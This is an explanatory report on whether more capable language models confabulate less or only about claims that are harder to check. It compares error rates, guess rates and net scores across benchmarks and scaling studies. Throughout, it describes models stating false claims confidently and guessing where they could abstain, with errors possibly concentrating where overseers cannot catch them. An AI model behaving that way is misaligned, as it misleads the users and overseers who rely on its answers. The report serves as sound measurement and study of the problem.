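# Will more capable AI models confabulate less, or only about things that are harder to check?

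## What is confabulation, and how is it counted?

A language model confabulates when it states a false or unsupported claim as fact. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write true and false claims in the same confident tone, so readers who do not already know the answer often cannot tell them apart.

Most people call such errors hallucinations, but NIST, the US government's standards agency, prefers "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists confabulation among the risks of generative AI and defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The definition also covers output that strays from the prompt or contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the same conversation. Some commenters had complained to NIST that "hallucination" attributes human qualities to a machine.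 They have a point, since a hallucination is a false perception, and a model that gets a birthday wrong hasn't misperceived anything. "Confabulation" also comes from psychiatry, where doctors use it for patients who fill gaps in memory with invented stories but don't intend to deceive. But as *Confabulation* (2024) notes, the word at least avoids suggesting that software has sensory experiences.

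Researchers have not agreed on what "confabulation" or "hallucination" means. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of them defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

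"Confabulation" has two narrow technical senses that contradict each other, from two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal of Oxford. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes when nothing relevant has changed. In its example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib names the right variant of a protein on one run and the wrong variant on the next. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that survive every rephrasing and every change of settings. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion", because another run can produce the right answer.

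The broad sense, which is close to NIST's, is the useful one for asking whether errors become rarer or just harder to check, because a false claim misleads an overseer whether or not the model would have got it right on another try. An overseer here is whoever or whatever judges a model's output, such as a user, an editor, an expert or a monitoring system. The words "as fact" exclude replies such as "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1921", in which the model signals its uncertainty.

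### Memory, sources and inference

Confabulations arise in three ways, which call for different checks. In one, a model gives a wrong answer from memory. Answering from memory, or parametric recall, means relying on the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, without looking anything up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

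A model may also misreport a document the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article about the US drug regulator approving the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary in which the regulator rejects it. Adding a detail the article never mentions also counts as misreporting if the summary presents it as the article's.

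A model may also have all the information it needs and still draw the wrong conclusion. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. It miscounted because models process text in chunks (tokens) that usually span several letters. A worse kind of confabulation, which NIST mentions, is the plausible reasoning a model gives to support a wrong answer.

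Technical papers often classify errors differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta, separates output that conflicts with the user's input from output that conflicts with the training data, and treats factual error as a third problem. Under this scheme, a model whose training data stops in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, although by the end of 2024 the right answer was Paris. That rule is reasonable for an engineer looking for the cause of an error, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

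Bang and colleagues also observe that an error against the input is generally easy to verify because the overseer has the input, but the evidence for an answer from memory could be anywhere in the training data. Retrieval, which means giving a model documents or web search to answer from, turns a memory question into a reading question, so it changes both the type of error and how to check for it.

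### How a model comes to state facts

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Nobody labels the sentences true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. It learns facts because they help it predict text. It learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, and the capitals of countries because they recur constantly. But it has trouble with the long tail of facts that each appear only a few times, such as a person's birthday, which it can't work out from a pattern. The model still has to produce a next token, and a wrong date is as grammatical as the right one. In post-training, developers use example conversations and ratings to make the model helpful,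 and they can also train it to reply "I don't know". But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that the great majority of popular tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Developers who select models on those scores therefore favor models that guess.

A fluent false answer looks like a true one because the model produces both by the same process. People who are making something up often become vague, and listeners notice, but a model's invention can be as specific as any fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

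### Error rate, guess rate and net score

The natural unit for counting is the claim, a single statement that can be true or false by itself. A long answer contains many claims, so Bang and colleagues have a model separate them before checking each against Wikipedia. In their example, a sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress yields three claims: the flag has a chrysanthemum design, a white background and a square shape. The sentence also includes a comparison of size with another flag's design, but the list of claims omits it. Omissions like this are one reason counts of claims in long answers are approximate.

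Short factual questions avoid the problem, because each reply contains one claim. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 such questions in fields from law to software for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The model being tested is instructed to answer only if it is confident, and another model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For example, when the question is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place in the requested units, 24.8 is right, 25 is partly right and 28.0 is wrong. A reply of "I'm not certain" is an abstention, the general term for saying "I don't know" or declining to answer.

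Four measures come out of these counts:

- **Accuracy** = right answers ÷ all questions
- **Error rate** = wrong answers ÷ all questions
- **Guess rate** = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + abstentions)
- **Net score** = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

Artificial Analysis calls the guess rate the "hallucination rate", but OpenAI uses that name for the error rate, and Bang and colleagues use it for wrong answers as a share of the questions a model attempted. The three measures can differ widely. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, another test of short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the rest. Its hallucination rate is therefore 33% by Artificial Analysis's definition, 26% by OpenAI's and 54% by Bang and colleagues'. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, so its rates are 99%, 75% and 76%, in the same order.

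All three versions agree that o4-mini is the worse of that pair. They need not agree. Take three imaginary models with 100 questions each, and leave partly right answers out of it:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate | Guess rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30% | 50% | 10 |
| Newer | 70 | 18 | 12 | 18% | 60% | 52 |
| Cautious | 50 | 5 | 45 | 5% | 10% | 45 |

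The older model has 60 questions it cannot get right, and it guesses on half of them. The newer model has only 30 and guesses on 60% of those. It makes 18 errors against the older model's 30 although its guess rate is higher, because

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate.

A headline that a new model "hallucinates more" can thus be correct about the guess rate even if the model gives its users fewer falsehoods.

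A newer model can also answer more questions correctly and still make more errors, if it guesses more often instead of declining to answer. Bang and colleagues put questions from Wikipedia to two versions of Meta's Llama, each with 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 got 30% right and the later Llama 3.3 got 40% right. But Llama 3.3 declined to answer only 20% of the time, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1, which puts its error rate at about 40%, up from 18%.

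The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a guess with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. The one-point penalty is arbitrary. Under it, the newer model in the table beats the cautious one, despite making more than three times as many errors. With a three-point penalty, the newer model would score 16 and the cautious one 35. The cautious model takes the lead once the penalty is a little over one and a half points. The right penalty depends on the use, and would presumably be higher in a hospital than in a casual quiz. The score also has an oddity, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge: a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 at the test's launch.

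Calibration is a separate measure of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that was wrong every time would be perfectly calibrated if it attached 0% confidence to every answer.

### Shrink and shift

"Shrink", one of two easily confused predictions about more capable models, is the hypothesis that they make fewer errors per claim. Testing it requires giving successive models the same questions and comparing their error rates, because changing the questions can change the scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original even though the models haven't changed.

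"Shift" is the hypothesis that a growing share of the errors falls on claims with low checkability. Checkability is how easily and reliably a given overseer can find out whether a claim is true, so it depends on the overseer as much as on the claim. Anyone can count the Ds in DEEPSEEK. A pharmacologist may know the target of sotorasib offhand, while a layperson has to look it up. NIST worries about doctors who rely on a false summary of a patient's records, and the only sure way to check such a summary is to read the records, which the doctor was using the summary to avoid. Rare facts can still be easy to check. An obscure birthday, for example, may be in a public register where anyone can find it in a minute.

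To test whether confabulation is shifting toward claims that are harder to check, researchers would sort claims by how hard they are to check before any model answers, then see whether the hardest group's share of the errors rises from one generation of models to the next. Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to this because they leave out claims that are hard to check. Every question in AA-Omniscience, for example, has a short, exact answer from an authoritative source, because otherwise nobody could grade it.

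Shrink and shift can both be true, since a total can fall while its hardest part makes up more of what remains. What hurts an overseer in the end is the undetected error, a false claim that gets past them. The expected number of these is a product:

undetected errors = claims × error rate × share of errors missed.

If an overseer reads 1,000 claims, 5% of them are false, and the overseer misses 40% of the false ones, 20 false claims get through. Shrink lowers the error rate. Shift raises the share of errors missed, even if the overseer works just as hard, because more of the errors are in claims that are hard to check. The number of claims also grows with use, so a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer undetected errors.

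Capability is how well a model performs across a broad range of tasks. It is distinct from parameter count, which is the number of weights in the model, and from training compute, which is the amount of arithmetic used in training and grows with both the parameter count and the quantity of text. The two Llamas had the same parameter count but behaved quite differently. Jackson and colleagues found that a high score for general capability did not reliably go with strong recall or a low guess rate. The large but older Llama 3.1 405B did better on their net score than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, both more capable models. Strong recall and a low guess rate don't always go together either. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the updated test, but Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guess rate.

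Model size alone doesn't reliably predict confabulation either. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models by asking them to classify microbes with made-up names, and let them answer that the species was unknown. GPT-5-nano, the smallest of its family, gave that answer 99.5% of the time, slightly more often than the full GPT-5 at 97.5%. The lowest rate, 8%, also came from a small model, Llama 3.2 3B.

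## Have error rates fallen as models have become more capable?

Error rates have fallen on questions with known answers, but not steadily. The best models of late 2026 give far fewer wrong answers than the best of late 2025. In between, several new models were wrong more often than the ones they replaced, and some of the largest drops in error rates came from models that declined to answer more often but got only slightly more questions right than earlier models.

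### Answers from memory

The most useful series is AA-Omniscience, because Artificial Analysis put the same questions to successive models for most of a year. The original set has 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics. In examples from Jackson and colleagues, models must name the county that contained a 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case (Faulkner) and the version of NumPy, a software library, in which one function began to accept an empty list (1.5.0). Models get no documents or web search.

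When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 points above the previous best. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33 in early 2026, and by August Claude Fable 5 led with 43 on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard.

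The net score's formula lets us separate the change in right answers from the change in wrong answers. Claude 4.1 Opus, then the leading model, got 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong. Nine months later, the new leader, Claude Fable 5, got 65% right and about 22% wrong. Newer training data can't explain much of this improvement, since fewer than 2% of the questions concern information that first became available in 2025.

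In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, on which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the top score, 54. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that the new version has 3,000 questions and warns against comparing its scores directly with old ones, such as the 4.8. The firm dropped the easy questions and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version, so the change probably didn't inflate the 54. But only scores on the original set can show how much models improved.

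The table tracks three companies' models on that original set. The figures come from the launch paper and from Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard at several dates in 2026. The error rate can be calculated from the other two columns, or from accuracy and the net score.

| Company | Model | Accuracy | Guess rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 87% | 53% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 91% | 40% |
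| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 61% | 33% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 62% | 24% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 63% | 22% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (November version) | 20% | 38% | 30% |
| | o1 | 35% | 69% | 45% |
| | o3 | 38% | 87% | 54% |
| | GPT-5 | 41% | 82% | 49% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 38% | 51% | 32% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 44% | 80% | 45% |
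| | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |

In almost every list, later models are more accurate, but their error rates often aren't lower. Claude Opus 4.6 was ten percentage points more accurate than Claude 4.1 Opus but made no fewer errors, because it guessed more often. GPT-4o was wrong less often than GPT-5.5, which is far more capable. GPT-4o gave the right answer only a fifth of the time, but on half of the questions it either declined to answer or was only partly right.

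Between the two most recent Gemini models in the table, the error rate fell from 40% to 22% with almost no change in accuracy, because Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer far more often when it didn't know. OpenAI made a similar change later in the year. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guess rate dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose by four points, so the error rate fell by nearly half. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists factuality among Astra's advances, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which are cheaper models, with similar methods.

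### Knowing more and guessing less

The most accurate models still guess often. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' autumn results, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, so it guessed on roughly 69% of the questions it didn't get right. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, behind the newer Claude Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts its guess rate at 59%. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol guessed slightly less, at 55%.

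Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, so its error rate can't be above 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy. It isn't a weak model, since Artificial Analysis credited it with returning Google to the top three laboratories. But its net score was not among the three highest, so it can't have got much more than 48% of the questions right, and it usually gave no answer to the rest, which were about half of the questions.

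Gemini 4 Carbon offers a better trade-off. Its guess rate of 11% and net score of 54 imply that it gets about 59% of questions right and between 4% and 5% wrong. Over 1,000 such questions, someone using Carbon instead of Claude Fable 5.1 would get about 90 fewer right answers and about 175 fewer wrong ones. That seems worthwhile for anyone who can't check the answers, but not for someone who can check them in seconds.

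A model doesn't need to be capable to have a low guess rate. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest in August 2026, at 1%, and it is so small that it presumably knew very few of the answers. Another small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, guessed on 99% of the questions it didn't get right.

MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b also show how weakly general capability predicted the net score at launch. Both scored well on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' average of ten other tests, but poorly on AA-Omniscience. On the early 2026 leaderboard, gpt-oss-120b answered about 72% of all questions incorrectly. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with public weights, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently guess less. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, with nine billion parameters, had a better net score than some larger models.

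The best model also depended on the subject, so a model with a high overall score can still be weak in a particular field. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and science.

The link with general capability may have strengthened since then. Claude Fable 5, which had the highest net score in August 2026, had also entered the Intelligence Index in first place that June. But the link is now harder to judge because the index includes AA-Omniscience. Accuracy on that test makes up 10% of the index and the guess rate another 5%, so a model that guesses less gets a higher capability score for that reason alone. The comparison at launch didn't have this problem.

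### The reversal of 2025

The best-known case of a newer model doing worse comes from PersonQA, OpenAI's in-house test of facts about public figures. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the successors to its reasoning model o1. The system card, a safety and performance report published with the models, gave hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

Yet o3 also got more answers right than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, which produces both more correct claims and more false ones. If all these figures are shares of the whole question set, o1 left 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. The smaller o4-mini got 36% right, and its errors have a simpler explanation, which is that it has less knowledge than the other two.

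AA-Omniscience ranks the three models in the same order, with error rates of 45% for o1, 54% for o3 and 60% for o4-mini, so the reversal is not specific to OpenAI's own test. The gap between o1 and o3 is smaller on AA-Omniscience, but o3 again answered slightly more questions correctly and declined to answer much less often.

The next generation reversed part of the increase. GPT-5 was wrong on 49% of the AA-Omniscience questions and GPT-5.1 on 32%, about the same as GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 then went back up to 45%. Some of that rise reflects a higher setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, because at medium effort GPT-5.2 was wrong on 38%. Even so, the 2025 increase looks like something that could recur with any release. More knowledge lets a model answer more questions correctly, but it doesn't by itself make the model decline the rest.

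GPT-6.2 Astra had a guess rate of 59% in November 2026, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. That may be another step back, but Artificial Analysis changed the questions in between, so we can't tell from these two figures.

### Claims in ChatGPT conversations

Most of what people ask is unlike the short questions in a test. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also measured errors in real ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing available. A grading model with web access picked out the factual claims in each response and checked them. The error rate here is the share of those claims that were wrong.

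| Model | Claims that were incorrect | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

In this table, gpt-5-main is the fast version of GPT-5 and gpt-5-thinking is the version that reasons before answering. By OpenAI's figures, o3 made roughly one false claim per response, while gpt-5-thinking made about one in every three responses. Gpt-5-thinking also made nearly as many correct claims as o3, so the improvement didn't come from making far fewer claims overall, though gpt-5-main did make fewer.

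This is a much larger improvement than the same generation of models made when answering from memory. On AA-Omniscience, the error rate fell only from 54% for o3 to 49% for GPT-5, or by about a tenth, whereas the share of incorrect claims in ChatGPT fell by almost two thirds. The tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to browsing alone. For example, ordinary conversations contain many easy claims. But a model that can look things up doesn't have to remember details such as the county of a farm in Arkansas. Someone who uses ChatGPT only with browsing could reasonably think that confabulation had become rare, even if they might see little change in the same model without it.

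GPT-4o and o3 made incorrect claims at almost the same rate, even though o3 was much better at mathematics and programming. The rate fell with the next generation of models.

OpenAI chose both the conversations and the grader, and nobody outside the company can rerun the test on the same data. Its later reports also draw on users' complaints. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for example, has a section on performance in cases that users flagged. These cases come from real use, but they leave out any errors that users didn't notice.

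### Changing questions and faulty answer keys

Replacing easy questions keeps a test useful for ranking new models, but it makes progress harder to see because it removes the questions that models now rarely get wrong. The questions in AA-Omniscience were selected for being hard, so a model's error rate on them is a poor guide to how often it is wrong in ordinary use.

The selection can also exaggerate progress. Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. Questions chosen partly because the models of 2025 failed them will make those models look worse than an unselected sample would. A later model with different gaps in its knowledge will score slightly higher than those models, even if it knows no more overall.

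OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, in 2024. The question writers had to find questions that OpenAI's models at the time sometimes got wrong. GPT-4o got 38% right and 61% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the answers in the key were incorrect.

In 2025 researchers at Google produced SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions with duplicates and unreliable answers removed. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it reported that the model got 72% of these right, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These accuracy figures don't show how many of the remaining questions each model got wrong and how many it declined to answer.

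An error rate of 3% in the answer key hardly mattered when models were wrong on 61% of the questions, but it matters a great deal now. If 3% of the answers in AA-Omniscience's key were wrong, and Gemini 4 Carbon answered those questions correctly, the grader would mark all of those answers as errors. They would make up most of Carbon's measured error rate of 4% to 5%. The best models may therefore be approaching the point where mistakes in the key account for as much of their measured error rate as their own mistakes do.

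Grading also adds some noise. Jackson and colleagues instruct the grading model to count "100.2 million" as correct when the answer key has 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partly right when the key has 28. A reply of "1.5" to the NumPy question is wrong because the correct answer is 1.5.0. The firm has also changed its grading over time. The accuracy it gave for Grok 4 was 39% at launch and 41% a few months later. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the grading of several tests, including AA-Omniscience, and reported slightly higher scores as a result. Effects of this size can't explain a rise in the top net score from 4.8 to 43, but they could easily explain a two-point difference between neighboring models on a leaderboard.

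### Only claims with a known answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience had to have a short, known answer, so the GPT-5 agent that wrote the questions revised or removed any that were ambiguous. It removed, for example, a question about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce per year at full capacity if copper cost 70 cents a pound.

That question was rightly removed, because its answer depends on assumptions it doesn't state. But people often ask language models questions like it. A mining analyst would want such an estimate and would have trouble telling a sound one from an invented one. People would have the same trouble with a model's answer about the likely cause of a company's decline or the balance of evidence on a treatment. No short answer key covers these questions, so the closed-book tests can't detect errors in the answers.

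The set is also narrow in language and geography. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries such as the United States and Britain. Testing with this set is therefore less likely to reveal an error about a land register in Indonesia than one about a farm in Arkansas, and an overseer who reads only English would also find the Indonesian error harder to catch.

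OpenAI's sample of ChatGPT traffic is closer to real use because users supplied the questions, but measuring errors still depends on the grader finding evidence. If no accessible source contradicts a false claim, the grader must either let it pass or leave it out of the count. Either way, the measured error rate is likely too low, especially for the claims that are hardest to check.

The series are therefore good evidence that models now make fewer errors on checkable claims, but almost no evidence about whether the remaining errors have shifted to claims that are harder to check. For example, a model that assists lawyers could halve its errors on case names and section numbers, which would raise its AA-Omniscience score, and still be wrong just as often about whether those cases support an argument.

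## Why do models get rare facts wrong, and does size fix it?

Models get rare facts wrong because those facts seldom appear in training text, and a model with limited storage loses the least repeated facts first. Larger models recall more rare facts, and recall improves fairly predictably with size. But developers can also make a model more capable without making it larger, and such a model may recall rare facts no better than the one it replaces.

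### Limited storage and uneven repetition

Writers mention a few subjects very often and most almost never. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured this for 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, and found that a concept's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank to the power 1.23. On that curve, the tenth most common concept appears about 17 times less often than the most common one, and the thousandth about 4,900 times less often.

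A model has to fit what it learns into its parameters. Researchers measure their capacity in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A university's founding year takes about nine bits if it could be any of about 500 years. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites two estimates of how much a model can hold. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and a co-author estimate about two bits per parameter, while John Morris and colleagues, using a different method, estimate about 3.6. At two bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters can hold two gigabytes of facts.

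That figure assumes ideal training, and how often a fact is repeated in training matters as well as the number of parameters. Xingyu Lu and colleagues estimated that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Ordinary pretraining goes over most web pages far fewer times.

A model can also store a rare fact too weakly to recall it. Models represent each concept as a direction in a space of many dimensions, and they learn far more concepts than the space has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The directions can't all be at right angles, so reading out one concept picks up interference from others. Two random directions in a space of N dimensions overlap by about 1/√N, so a space with 100 times as many dimensions has about a tenth of the interference. Smith and colleagues assume that repetition in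 training strengthens a concept's signal, and that the model recalls the concept when its signal exceeds the interference. Rare concepts have the weakest signals, so a small model loses them first. Their data fit this account but, as they acknowledge, don't rule out others.

In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question rises with the number of training documents that mention the question's subject. The same year, Alex Mallen and colleagues found that models answering from memory are reliable only about popular subjects. But there was not yet a formula that combined a fact's rarity with the model's size.

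### A formula for recalling references

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in OpenAlex, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. They told the models to return only a list, so the experiment measures what models can recall, not whether they would admit ignorance if given the chance.

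The models produced 8,913 references. SourceVerify, an automated checking service, searched for each one in OpenAlex, Google Scholar and other indexes, then compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier. Matching details raised the reference's score, and contradicted details lowered it. The researchers multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

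They then fitted a curve to the results of 16 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) with between one billion and 405 billion parameters:

**quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)**

σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and equals one half when z is zero. S is the number of works in OpenAlex whose title or abstract matches the topic. The researchers used it as a proxy for the topic's frequency in the training data, which they couldn't see. P is the number of parameters in billions. Smith and colleagues don't state that unit, but no other fits. With P in millions, for example, the formula would predict an average quality of about 0.8 for the smallest model, which scored 0.08.

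Take a model with 70 billion parameters and the topic of voter turnout, which has 10,283 works. The size term is 1.48 × 1.845 = 2.73 and the topic term is 0.46 × 4.012 = 1.85. Adding them and subtracting 5.19 leaves −0.61, and σ(−0.61) is 0.35. The same calculation for other sizes and topics gives these predictions:

| Topic | Works in OpenAlex | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
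| Climate change | 1,222,665 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Voter turnout | 10,283 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Biometric voter registration | 171 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The 70-billion-parameter model reaches a quality of one half on topics with about 220,000 published works. The 405-billion-parameter model needs only about 800 works, while the 8-billion-parameter model would need about 240 million, far more than exist for any topic in the study.

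Size therefore helps a good deal. By this formula, a topic with a tenth as much literature needs a model about twice as large for the same quality. But as models grow, the remaining errors become more concentrated in rare topics. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters cuts the shortfall from a perfect score from 0.74 to 0.19 on climate change, but only from 0.96 to 0.65 on rural dropout prevention. The rare topic's shortfall is 1.3 times the common one's at the smaller size and 3.5 times at the larger. The ratio would eventually level off at about eight, because under the formula both shortfalls shrink at the same rate once quality is high.

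On this evidence, confabulation shrinks and also shifts toward rare topics, though rare claims aren't always hard to check.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural topic too. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and rounding doesn't explain the difference. The data support roughly "tens of trillions" and nothing more precise. Moving the first coefficient up or down by its standard error of 0.09, with the others fixed, gives anything from 18 to 65 trillion. The estimate also extends the curve far beyond its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters.

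Within topics, larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion version. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, mostly filled in a template. Only 22 of its 215 references were verifiable, and eight of its nine political science references were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

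### How far to trust the formula

The formula explains about 60% of the variance in quality (R² = 0.60). Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 points. Much of the rest presumably comes from how developers trained each model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05, although they are the same size. The later Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, worse than the 0.61 of Llama 3.1 70B.

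The study covered only references, which are unusually well indexed compared with other facts, and only topics in English. It is also correlational, since nobody varied a topic's frequency while holding everything else constant. Developers may also give their larger models better training data. A proper test would train models from scratch on text in which the researchers control how often each fact appears.

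Another weakness of the topic count is that it measures how many papers a model can choose from as well as frequency. A model asked to name ten papers on climate change can pick the most famous of 1.2 million, while ten papers on rural dropout prevention are nearly a third of everything OpenAlex lists on the topic. Part of the difference between the two scores may therefore come from the task rather than from how well the model knows any particular paper.

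Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. To limit the conflict, the other four authors ran the comparison with human reviewers and left out his ratings. SourceVerify agreed with the reviewers 94% of the time. In all 17 disagreements, it failed to confirm a real paper whose reference had at least one wrong detail. The scores are therefore more likely to understate recall than overstate it.

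### Newer models of the same size

Smith and colleagues compared models of different sizes. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, also asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Li's test, first released in April 2026, has 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out from other knowledge, such as the year that Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university, began (2014).

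Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity by giving them to six "landmark" models of increasing size, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question belongs to tier 3 if the third landmark gets it right and the second doesn't. Questions that all six get wrong go in tier 7. Many of the hardest questions ask for the research field of a little-known computer scientist and a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. A model's score is its average accuracy across the tiers, and "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer.

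Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. A straight line on the logarithm of size explains 91% of the variance in accuracy. The 60% from Smith and colleagues isn't directly comparable because it covers individual topics, where scores are noisier. When they averaged the scores for each model, size alone explained 79%.

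A tenfold increase in size added about 30 points in tier 4 but only 8 in tier 6 and 2 in tier 7. This difference is partly due to how the test was built, because an open model with a trillion parameters had already failed the questions in the top two tiers. Still, increasing size did little to improve the open models of 2023 to 2026 on the rarest facts. The best closed models did better. GPT-5.5 got 67% of tier 6 right, but none of the leading models got more than about 28% of tier 7 right.

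Li then looked for improvement over time in 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. According to an earlier finding, the "Densing Law", the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves about every three and a half months. If that applied to rare facts, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

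No gain was detectable, although a slow one remains possible. The top of the interval would be equivalent to multiplying the parameter count by about 1.8 each year, compared with the factor of nearly 11 that the Densing Law implies.

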